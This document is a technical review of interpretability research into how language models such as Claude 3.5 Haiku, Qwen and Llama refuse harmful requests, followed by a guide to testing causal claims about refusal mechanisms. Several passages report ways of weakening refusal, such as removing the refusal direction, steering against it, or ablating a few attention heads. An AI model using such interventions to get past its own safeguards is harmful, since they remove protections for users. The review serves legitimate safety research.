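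The replacement model makes mistakes. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference from the original model, and they freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The input to any feature is then a plain sum. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s\, w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is fixed for that prompt. An attribution graph shows each contribution as a link. With invented numbers, the links into a "harmful request" feature might look like this:

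| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing chemicals | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Conversation with an assistant | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cleaning | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 2.5. If the threshold is 1, the feature activates with that value.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. To measure a node's influence on the output, they ignore the links' signs, scale the links into each node so that they sum to 1, multiply these shares along every path to the output, and add up the results. In the example, the feature for chemical dangers supplies 2.0 of the 3.3 total input to the harmful-request feature, or 61%. If the harmful-request feature supplies half the input to a refusal feature, and the refusal feature supplies 80% of the input to the word "I", this path has an influence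 of $0.61 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \approx 0.24$. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, by apparent meaning.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check whether other features and the reply change as the graph predicts.

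### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder for Haiku has a reconstruction error of about 22%. Error terms have no incoming links, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled lettering, that Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the words of the request were error terms, and the researchers could not find where the refusal features got their input.

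Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits part of the computation: it shows what an attention head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to features next to option B but doesn't show how the model picked that option. The graph of a refusal would have the same gap if the refusal depended on a head singling out one dangerous phrase.

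Each graph also covers only one prompt, because the attention patterns and error terms change with the prompt. It omits features that could have activated but didn't, so it is poorly suited to explaining why a model failed to refuse. The replacement model responds to interventions somewhat differently from the original, and the difference grows over later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

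### Bleach and ammonia

The main example of refusal in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude 3.5 Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses the combination, which produces a toxic gas. No word in the request is alarming by itself, so the model can't be refusing because of a single keyword.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces the graph back from "I", because Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize". The paper reports several kinds of features, including some for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" and some for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. A chain then runs from features for harmful requests, through features for an assistant refusing, to features that promote "I" at the start of a refusal. The graph also contains features for an assistant warning a user, which the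 assistant and refusal features inhibit.

The researchers suppressed three groups of features in turn and recorded Haiku's most likely reply:

| Features suppressed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the chemicals | Haiku complies, and adds a warning only later |
| Harmful request | Closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | An immediate warning not to mix the two |

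The first result supports the link from specific knowledge of the danger to refusal. The second suggests that this knowledge can also affect the reply without passing through the harmful-request features. The third is the most impressive because the graph predicts a warning when the features for an ordinary conversation are suppressed, while a simpler account in which harm just leads to refusal gives no reason to expect one.

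However, each row shows one reply to one prompt, and the interventions were strong. The researchers set the features to −2 or −3 times their normal activation, although activations are never negative without intervention. Moving a feature from $a$ to $-2a$ changes it three times as much as removing it would. Their method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the changes in other features, so they give most weight to the replies.

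Lindsey and colleagues estimated how features interact across prompts in general to see whether the chain extends beyond cleaning products. The features that feed a general harmful-request feature include ones for assassination, criminals and blackmail. Features for particular harms like these mostly activate on ordinary text, while harmful-request features mostly activate in conversations with an assistant. In graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. They fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than one yes-or-no signal.

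Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining and that post-training connects them to a general concept of a harmful request. Part of their evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This evidence is weak because what a dictionary learns depends on its training text. They also suggest that the refusal directions found in other models may represent harm in general. This would fit the chain in Haiku if those directions correspond to the chain's harmful-request stage.

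Haiku declines for lack of knowledge in a different way. Asked which sport the fictitious Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The "can't answer" features are on by default because they receive input from features that are active in any conversation with an assistant. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers inhibit them. Boosting the known-answer features on the Batkin question cut the probability of opening with "I" from 99.7% to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely answer. In the reverse test, boosting the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

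Danger therefore triggers one kind of refusal while familiarity suppresses the other, which is good evidence that the two have different triggers, at least in Haiku. Both refusals begin with "I", but that doesn't show that they share a final stage.

### Attention heads and MLP blocks in open models

Most circuit studies of open models use larger units than features. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared attention and MLP blocks in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They scored each hidden state $h$ with the logit lens, using a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens:

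$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

where $z_r(h)$ is the lens's score for token $r$. The change in this number across a block measures how much the block "writes" refusal. If an MLP block raises it by 2 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 1.5.

Probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better using the outputs of attention blocks than those of MLP blocks, especially in early layers. But in all 18 chat models, the MLP blocks together contributed more to the harm-selective refusal signal than the attention blocks did. Post-training increased this MLP contribution in every pair of base and chat models, but did not consistently make harm easier for probes to detect. The median share of positive MLP contributions made in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%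 after post-training.

The logit lens can miss what earlier layers store in other coordinates, so it may exaggerate the role of late layers. The comparison between base and chat models is more robust because this bias affects both. Weng and colleagues also tested the connection directly by altering early attention outputs, which shifted the final score. Restoring the original outputs of later MLP blocks undid much more of this shift than restoring those of later attention blocks.

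Studies of individual heads agree less. In Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues found that refusals were spread over late heads that differed from task to task. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied a model with its reasoning switched off, which left an empty pair of thinking markers in the template. The heads that attended to this empty span on harmful requests and mattered most for refusal were concentrated in the lower layers. Removing them lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did.

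Both findings could be true of one model if early heads collect information and late heads help turn it into a reply. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) tests whether late heads depend on early ones in this way. It finds candidate early heads by exchanging activations between runs, then removes them to see whether the contributions of later heads change. It applies the full analysis to three architectures and only screens nine further models. The paper claims to locate one point in the path where researchers can intervene, but not the origin of the refusal direction.

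We shouldn't expect the same attention heads to recur across models, since a head in Llama has no natural counterpart in Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues found that even models trained from the same base can differ when the training method varies. Their search began by patching whole layers and then examined components only in the most influential layers, so it could have missed components that matter in combination.

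Feature-level results are also messy. Some of the features that Prakash and colleagues linked to refusal in Gemma and Llama were for harm and violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation. The researchers suggest that the labels may be poor. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their Haiku example because the method had worked on it, which may be another reason its chain is easier to read.

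### Before and after the refusal direction

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) looked in Qwen2.5-7B for the components that write the refusal direction and those that read it. They treated every contribution from one attention or MLP block to another as a link and searched separately before and after layer 15, where they had measured the direction.

For the first half, they compared a normal run on a harmful prompt with a run from which they had removed the direction. A connected set of 699 links, out of about 261,000, was enough to restore 99% of the component along the direction. They tested the effect on replies with a larger set, the 3,000 highest-scoring links:

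| Condition | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Normal run | 93.8% |
| Direction removed | 6.3% |
| Direction removed, but the 3,000 links keep their normal values | 95.3% |
| Only the 3,000 links disrupted | 20.3% |

They also measured refusal log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the reply opens with a refusal. Disrupting the 3,000 links lowered this from 4.94 to −9.73, while disrupting random sets of links barely changed it. The researchers then restored a single number at layer 15 for each prompt token, the state's component along the refusal direction. The log-odds recovered to 4.10, which is

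$$\frac{4.10 + 9.73}{4.94 + 9.73} \approx 94\%$$

of the loss. Almost everything these links contribute to the first word of a refusal therefore passes through the direction. Neither steering nor ablation could have shown this, because neither connects the direction to its sources.

After layer 15, 8,000 links carried most of the effect of steering against refusal. Full steering reduced refusals from 98% to 3%, and steering through these links alone reduced them to 9%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that links that carry an artificial signal may not be the ones that produce ordinary refusals.

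The first half has a similar limitation because both runs used the same harmful prompt. The circuit shows which links rebuild the direction after its removal, not what in the request triggered it. Comparing the harmful prompt with a matched harmless one would be a better test. The researchers made this kind of comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They switched the model between sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. The component along a direction that effectively steers sycophancy accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour. The refusal direction might account for a larger share in such a comparison, but its 94% doesn't establish that.

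A direction seems to be a useful intermediate step between prompt and reply. A circuit built in two halves around layer 15 needed 10,699 links to recover about 86% of the refusal score, whereas a direct search from input to output needed 21,605. But nobody can read 10,699 unnamed links as an explanation. Haiku's graph is readable, but it relies on a replacement model and human labels, and it covers only one prompt at a time. Any such circuit also leaves open whether a different set of links would do equally well.

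### Models that reason before they reply

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its reply. An attribution graph for the first word of the reply takes all that text as given, and might show only that the model had already written "must refuse". Explaining that phrase and the text before it requires more graphs. The model also samples each token partly at random, so a second run on the same request can follow different reasoning and end differently.

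Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used this randomness to find where the decision to refuse is made. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated up to five lines of reasoning and five replies from each, then scored the replies from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one line of reasoning always led to 0 and another always to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the replies but zero within each line. In all four models tested, fixing the reasoning made the scores much less variable. In GPT-OSS-20B the remaining standard deviation averaged 0.003, so the degree of compliance was almost settled once the reasoning was complete.

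To find where in the reasoning the outcome was settled, the researchers took 32 requests per model whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In a version of Llama-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, the first few sentences largely determined whether the model refused, and often the first sentence alone did. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

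Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. But the two models differ in size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method. The results also don't cover requests that a model refuses no matter what it writes first, which were common for GPT-OSS-20B.

Studies of hidden states suggest different timing. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the models' reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score for harmful requests rose, stayed high and then dropped sharply at the tokens that close the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. The researchers conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse until something suppresses that intention.

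The probe may not measure an intention to refuse, though. Its examples of refusal were replies to harmful requests from AdvBench, and its other examples came from UltraChat, a set of general conversations, so a probe that detected harmful subject matter would have done just as well. If the probe does detect subject matter, the high scores show that the model continues to represent the harm, and it may never have been about to refuse.

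The interventions are better evidence. Yin and colleagues passed each attention head's output through the probe and found a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the refusal score. Removing about 3% of the heads reduced harmful replies to below 10%, so these heads help produce harmful replies, regardless of what the probe measures. The study did not examine MLP blocks in the same way.

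Weng and colleagues seem to find the reverse in six Qwen reasoning models. MLP blocks contributed little to refusal a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. Their median refusal score then jumped to 16.8 just before the reply, close to the 13.9 measured with reasoning switched off. But the score is based on words that open a refusal or an answer, and a model in the middle of its reasoning is about to write neither, so the score would be low there even if the outcome were already certain. Weng and colleagues could decode harm throughout the reasoning, which fits the simpler reading of Yin and colleagues' probe.

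Resampling is therefore the better way to tell when the outcome is settled, and it could also show where to start a trace. In the imitation-trained Llama, the trace would often start at the first sentence of the reasoning, which is not much harder to study than the first words of an ordinary refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, it would have to cover many sentences, each of which slightly changes the odds of refusal.

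## How can a proposed refusal mechanism be tested for causality?

A refusal direction, a list of features and an attribution graph are all hypotheses about what makes a model refuse. Researchers can test them in much the same way, by changing the part of the model that the hypothesis identifies and comparing the replies with what it predicted. The difficult part is choosing changes that would produce different replies if the hypothesis were wrong.

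### Write down the hypothesis and a rival

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model represents harm at the last token of the request ($H$), that this produces a refusal signal at the last template token ($R$), and that $R$ makes the model begin with "I cannot":

$$\text{request} \to H \to R \to \text{reply}$$

According to a rival hypothesis, the words of the request produce the two signals separately, and $H$ plays no part in refusing:

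$$H \leftarrow \text{request} \to R \to \text{reply}$$

Both diagrams predict that, on ordinary prompts, $H$ and $R$ rise together, probes can read both, and the model refuses harmful requests. Both also predict that the model will answer if $R$ is removed, so that test can't distinguish them either. Their predictions differ when $H$ is set to its harmless value without changing the wording of the request. The first diagram predicts that $R$ falls and the model answers, while the rival predicts that $R$ stays the same and the model refuses.

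Researchers should write down such predictions, including the expected effect sizes, before running the experiment, because almost any result can look like confirmation afterwards. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) registered two limits on the size of the result before repeating a test of a GPT-2 circuit on 24 new prompts. The results for all eight prompt templates met both limits.

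### Patch in both directions

Researchers can put a state from a harmless request into a run on a harmful one and see whether refusals fall, or do the reverse and see whether they rise. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | State from a harmful request | State from a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 95% refused | 35% refused |
| **Harmless request** | 50% refused | 5% refused |

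Random changes of the same size move the refusal rate by only 4 points, so general disturbance explains little of what happens here.

Let $Y(a, m)$ be the refusal rate when the request is of kind $a$ and the state comes from a request of kind $m$, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The total effect of harmfulness is

$$\text{TE} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = 95 - 5 = 90 \text{ points}$$

The indirect effect is the part that passes through the state. Each direction of patching gives its own version:

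$$\text{IE}_{\text{remove}} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) = 95 - 35 = 60$$

$$\text{IE}_{\text{insert}} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) = 50 - 5 = 45$$

The direct effect is what harmfulness still does when the state keeps its harmless value, so it must travel by other routes:

$$\text{DE} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0) = 35 - 5 = 30$$

The state therefore accounts for 67% of the total effect when researchers remove the harmful state, and for 50% when they insert it. It would be a mistake to average the two figures, because they answer different questions. The gap between them is an interaction:

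$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 95 - 35 - 50 + 5 = 15$$

and the total effect is $45 + 30 + 15 = 90$. The last 15 points appear only when the harmful state and the rest of the harmful request occur together. One possible reason is that a later component needs both the refusal signal and a dangerous phrase among the words of the request, which a cake recipe doesn't supply. Another is that a state describing a bomb fits badly into a run about a cake, so later layers respond to it less.

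A gap like this may reflect only the percentage scale or chance, so both should be checked before interpreting it. Percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. Converting the four rates to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, changes the shares to 61% and 50%, so the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on the number of prompts. If each rate came from 100 separate prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about 0 to 30 points. With 400 prompts for each rate, it would run from about 8 to 22.

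*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this decomposition for transformers and points out that the standard names are ambiguous. The "natural indirect effect" here is 45 points under Judea Pearl's definition but 60 under Tyler VanderWeele's, so a paper that reports this effect should include the formula.

Results from the two directions can differ much more than in the invented example. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied the GPT-2 Small circuit that picks Mary rather than John as the recipient of a gift. Inserting the output of one attention head raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.58, the most of the model's 144 heads. Removing it lowered the preference by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Nine other heads ranked in the top 26 when removed, but only one of them did when inserted. Patching in just one direction would miss heads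 that stand out only in the other.

The size of the interaction also depends on the prompts. To a good approximation, it is

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the patched component's output differs between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the same for everything that bypasses the component, and the matrix $\bar{H}$ measures the average curvature of the score. Halving both differences cuts the interaction to a quarter if the curvature stays the same. In GPT-2 Small, the two directions ranked the heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On another task, with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.51. Closely matched requests should likewise make a refusal experiment easier to interpret, though they test less of the mechanism.

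### Change two parts at once

Patching one place at a time can fail to distinguish between two hypotheses. Suppose turning $H$ off also turns $R$ off, as in the first diagram. The model might refuse whenever $R$ is on, or only when $H$ and $R$ are both on.

| Change during a harmful request | $H$ | $R$ | If $R$ is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | On | Refuses | Refuses |
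| Turn $H$ off | Off | Off | Answers | Answers |
| Turn $R$ off | On | Off | Answers | Answers |
| Turn $H$ off and hold $R$ on | Off | On | Refuses | Answers |

Only the last row separates them, and it requires two simultaneous interventions. Inserting $R$ into a harmless request also produces $R$ without $H$, but then the rest of the request differs too.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single patches can miss. They consider hypotheses that are polynomials of degree three or less in the outputs of the patched sites, with linear connections between the sites. For two sites, single patches constrain 7 of the 10 dimensions in the space of these polynomials, leaving 30% undetectable. For five sites, they constrain 16 of 56 dimensions, leaving 71% undetectable.

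Real networks are less extreme. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, single patches were always at least somewhat sensitive to each of these hypotheses. But in 171 of the runs, patching both sites together made the expected interaction over ten times more visible.

Such interactions can be small. Kadu and colleagues measured one directly in the circuit for naming recipients. Changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its usual size, a result they treat as exploratory. Other interactions in the same circuit are large. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their values from another prompt, the preference for the right name fell by about 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is working and push towards the wrong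 name when it isn't. Components outside a refusal circuit could behave the same way, so researchers should test them both with the circuit intact and with it disrupted.

### Vary the dose

A full patch replaces one state with another, but researchers can also go part of the way:

$$x(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, x_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\, x_{\text{harmless}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ the harmless state replaces the harmful request's state. Values above 1 push the state beyond the harmless one. If refusals begin to fall only at $\alpha = 3$, the state can control refusal, but this is only weak evidence that it does so for ordinary requests, whose states don't lie that far out.

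Varying the dose also lets researchers compare patched requests with unpatched ones. Some borderline requests will naturally have states about halfway between the two averages. If the model refuses about half of these, and about half of the harmful requests patched to the same point, it probably uses the state in the same way in both cases. The two refusal rates need not match exactly. In the invented example, 30 points of the effect bypass the state, so refusals should fall less steeply under patching than across unpatched requests.

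### Compare with random changes

Any large enough change to a hidden state can disrupt a reply. To measure this general damage, researchers draw a random vector, scale it to the length of the change being tested, and add it at the same layers and positions. If the experiment ablates features, they instead ablate the same number of random features that are about as active on the same prompts. Ablating inactive features would change nothing, so the effect of the features being tested would look large by comparison.

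A proposed vector should be compared with many random vectors. If it were compared with five and were no better than random, it would still outperform all five about one time in six. It takes 19 random vectors to reduce that chance to one in 20. Kadu and colleagues drew 200 random directions for each run and checked whether the predicted interaction exceeded the interactions for 95% of them.

Random changes rule out general damage as an explanation, but not rivals such as the state representing the request's topic. To test for such rivals, researchers can swap in a value that should make no difference. If a state matters only because it represents harm, the model should still refuse a request about malware when the state's value is replaced with its value from a request about fraud. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a systematic version called causal scrubbing, in which researchers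 replace activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and check that the behaviour stays the same.

### Use enough prompts

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to attach confidence intervals to patching results. The usual score is the share of the normal behaviour that a patch recovers:

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corrupt}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

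where $g$ is a measure such as the refusal rate. Inserting the harmful state in the invented example gives $(50 - 5)/(95 - 5) = 0.5$. Asiaee sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because the statistical guarantees need a bounded score. It is worth reporting the original values as well. A patch that overshoots threefold, as one learned direction did in an earlier example, would otherwise look like a perfect one.

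For a score between 0 and 1, the number of tests that guarantees a margin of error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$ is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 tests, and a margin of 10 points requires 185. The formula behind these numbers is conservative, and exact intervals for yes-or-no outcomes can be narrower. It applies only if the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the results are checked.

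Researchers should also describe the prompts and interventions that a score covers. If 500 of the test prompts concern malware and 20 concern fraud, a simple average almost entirely reflects the effect on malware prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging the effect within each dataset and then across datasets, so that each dataset counts equally. Researchers could do the same with categories of harm. They should also show the spread across prompts, because refusals can fall on average even if the patch makes the model start refusing some requests.

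### Try new categories, templates and models

A mechanism found on requests about malware and fraud should predict what happens with requests about weapons or harassment, without refitting. Changing the chat template is a separate test. Much of the evidence comes from template tokens, and a vector could depend on their exact wording. As with probes, new prompts are informative only if they don't share a shortcut with the old ones, such as final punctuation. They should include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

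Hidden states in different models have different coordinates, so a vector found in one model usually can't be used in another. Researchers can instead test the method by repeating it in the new model and checking whether the resulting vector has the predicted effects there. A failure limits the claim to the first model but doesn't refute it.

### Measure what else changes

If a model refuses 35% of harmful requests after a patch and 20% of its replies are gibberish, it answers only 45% of the requests. Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as an answer would put that figure at 65%. Researchers therefore need at least three categories: refusals, coherent answers and everything else.

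Researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and to test unrelated abilities such as arithmetic and general knowledge. A drop in those abilities shows that the state carries other information or that the patch did wider damage, but the state may still play a part in refusal. The reply inversion test can help show whether an intervention changed the model's judgement of harm or only its wording.

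### Match the model with an algorithm

The tests so far examine one or two parts at a time, but causal abstraction tests a whole explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the explanation as a simple algorithm and tests whether the network behaves like it, both on ordinary inputs and when someone changes corresponding parts of the algorithm and the network.

Take an algorithm for refusal with two variables. $H$ is 1 if the request is harmful, and $U$ is 1 if the model is unable to do what it asks. The algorithm refuses if either is 1:

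$$\text{refuse} = \max(H, U)$$

In an interchange intervention, researchers take two requests, called the base and the source. They run the algorithm on the base but give one variable the value it has for the source. They then do the same in the network, by copying the part of the hidden state that is supposed to represent that variable from the source run into the base run.

| Base request | Source request | Variable exchanged | Algorithm's reply |
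|---|---|---|---|
| Write a defamatory article ($H=1$, $U=0$) | List benefits of yoga ($H=0$, $U=0$) | $H$ | Answer |
| List benefits of yoga | Write a defamatory article | $H$ | Refuse |
| Transcribe a missing recording ($H=0$, $U=1$) | List benefits of yoga | $H$ | Refuse |
| Transcribe a missing recording | List benefits of yoga | $U$ | Answer, with an invented transcript |

If $v$ is the unit direction that is supposed to represent $H$, the exchange in the network is

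$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot x_{\text{source}} - v \cdot x_{\text{base}})\, v$$

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same reply:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's reply}_i = \text{algorithm's reply}_i\big]$$

Suppose a model matches the algorithm in 90, 80, 30 and 60 out of 100 exchanges for the four rows. The IIA is $260/400 = 65\%$, but the third row is more informative than the average. In that row, exchanging $H$ should not have affected the response to the request about the recording, since both requests are harmless, yet the model usually stopped refusing. The direction chosen for $H$ apparently carries a more general tendency to refuse.

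A high IIA can also be misleading if most exchanges shouldn't change the reply. When half of the requests are harmful and none is beyond the model's abilities, a random base and source have the same value of $H$ half of the time. A network whose replies were unaffected by the exchanges would then score about 50%. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the exchanges that should change the reply.

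Researchers can test every case when the problem is small enough. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to check whether two pairs of shapes either both match or both don't. Each of the four positions could hold one of three shapes, which gave 81 inputs, and the network agreed with a simple algorithm under every permitted exchange of internal values between inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so any interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for refusal is an estimate from a sample.

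When the direction that represents a variable is unknown, distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the hidden states that maximizes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used it to match Alpaca, an instruction-following model, with algorithms that have two true-or-false variables. Agreement between the network and the algorithm may not reveal where each variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that locating the variables requires explicitly assigning parts of the network to them, with no part assigned to two variables.

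### When the match is too easy

The result of a causal test depends on how freely researchers may translate between the network and the proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible translation is allowed, however complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm that gives the same replies.

An absurd algorithm for refusal could compute two variables, each directly from the request. $E$ is 1 if the request has an even number of letters, and $D$ is 1 if the request is harmful or has an even number of letters, but not both. The algorithm refuses if $E$ and $D$ differ, which happens exactly when the request is harmful, because the letter count cancels out. But exchanging $E$ between an even and an odd request reverses the reply, because $D$ keeps its old value. A flexible enough translation between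 hidden states and these variables can make the network do the same. Every request produces a different hidden state, so the translation can work like a lookup table and send each combination of values created by an exchange to a state that already produces the required reply.

The proof has five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and no two of them may produce the same hidden state at any layer. Every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must already solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for language models but acknowledge that some can fail.

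The experiments go further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. When the task was to name the recipient of a gift, non-linear translations reached an IIA of 100% in language models with random, untrained weights. Linear translations followed a model's real performance more closely as training progressed, though they also sometimes scored above it.

The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an old worry in philosophy that any physical system would count as running any program under a loose enough translation. They argue that the choice of translation is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction, and the failure on new names supports this. A real representation of harm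 should carry over to new requests, whereas a lookup table for letter counts would fail on them.

Most research on refusal uses directions, which are linear, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But linear translations can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such matches in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The method combined two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is unrelated to that separation.

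The same thing could happen with refusal. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for French and −1 for English, and later layers ignore it. The model refuses if the second number is above zero. A harmless English request has the state $(-1, -0.5)$ and a harmless French one $(1, -0.5)$. Exchanging the component along $v = (0.71,\ 0.71)$ gives the English request the state

$$(-1,\ -0.5) + 1.41 \times (0.71,\ 0.71) \approx (0,\ 0.5)$$

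and the model refuses. It looks as though French causes refusals. The second number affects ordinary replies, unlike in the subspace illusion described earlier, where the part that could change the output was normally dormant. In this case ordinary replies expose the mistake, because the model answers harmless requests in French. A false feature that usually accompanies harm, such as a certain style of writing, would be harder to detect. *Parasite Features* concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

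### When several explanations pass

Even without elaborate translations, more than one explanation can pass a test perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is on but not both, or checking whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first.

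The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect matches between those algorithms and parts of the network.

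The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median count for the circuit method rose from 38 to about 910,000. The number fell when the researchers trained networks on more tasks at once, up to four. Language models use the same neurons for many tasks, so they might have fewer alternative explanations, but nobody has shown this. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

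Méloux and colleagues used very small networks and simple logical tasks, and a circuit passed their test if it gave the right answers on its own. That standard doesn't require an explanation of the rest of the network. Some of the circuits may be real duplicates, in which case a full explanation would include them all. The researchers suggest accounting for every component, including those outside the circuit, and testing an explanation in several ways.

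One pragmatic view is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. For refusal, this is reasonable as long as the explanations that fit the evidence make the same predictions about the requests that matter. Two proposed circuits might both fit the model's behaviour on a set of malware requests but make different predictions about weapons requests, so the next experiment should use requests for which their predictions differ.

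In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose a reporting standard for such cases. Researchers should state whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For patching, the main assumptions are that the chosen components include every causal route, that the patch doesn't activate dormant routes, and that the score measures the behavior being studied. A study of refusal would have trouble meeting the last assumption if it only counted stock phrases.

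Lin and Liu found no section devoted to the assumptions behind causal claims in ten papers they selected, or in 30 more that two people coded. The second result is weak evidence, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. The case for stating these assumptions doesn't depend on the count, though, because readers need to know them to judge a causal claim.

### What each test supports

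| Test | Claim it supports | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Put the harmless state into harmful requests | The model partly relies on this state to refuse them | A backup hides part of the effect, or an unnatural state disrupts the reply |
| Put the harmful state into harmless requests | The state can raise refusals without a harmful request | The patch works through a route that is normally inactive |
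| Change two parts together | One part's effect does or doesn't depend on the other | A third part matters too |
| Vary the dose | The effect occurs within the natural range | Each value is normal but the combination is not |
| Compare with random vectors or features | General damage doesn't explain the effect | Topic or style explains it |
| Use new categories, templates and models | The result holds beyond the prompts and model that produced it | The new prompts share a shortcut with the old ones |
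| Measure over-refusal and other abilities | The effect is fairly specific to refusing harmful requests | The state carries information that no test covered |
| Exchange variables with an algorithm | The network behaves like the algorithm under the exchanges tested | Another algorithm, or another part of the network, fits equally well |
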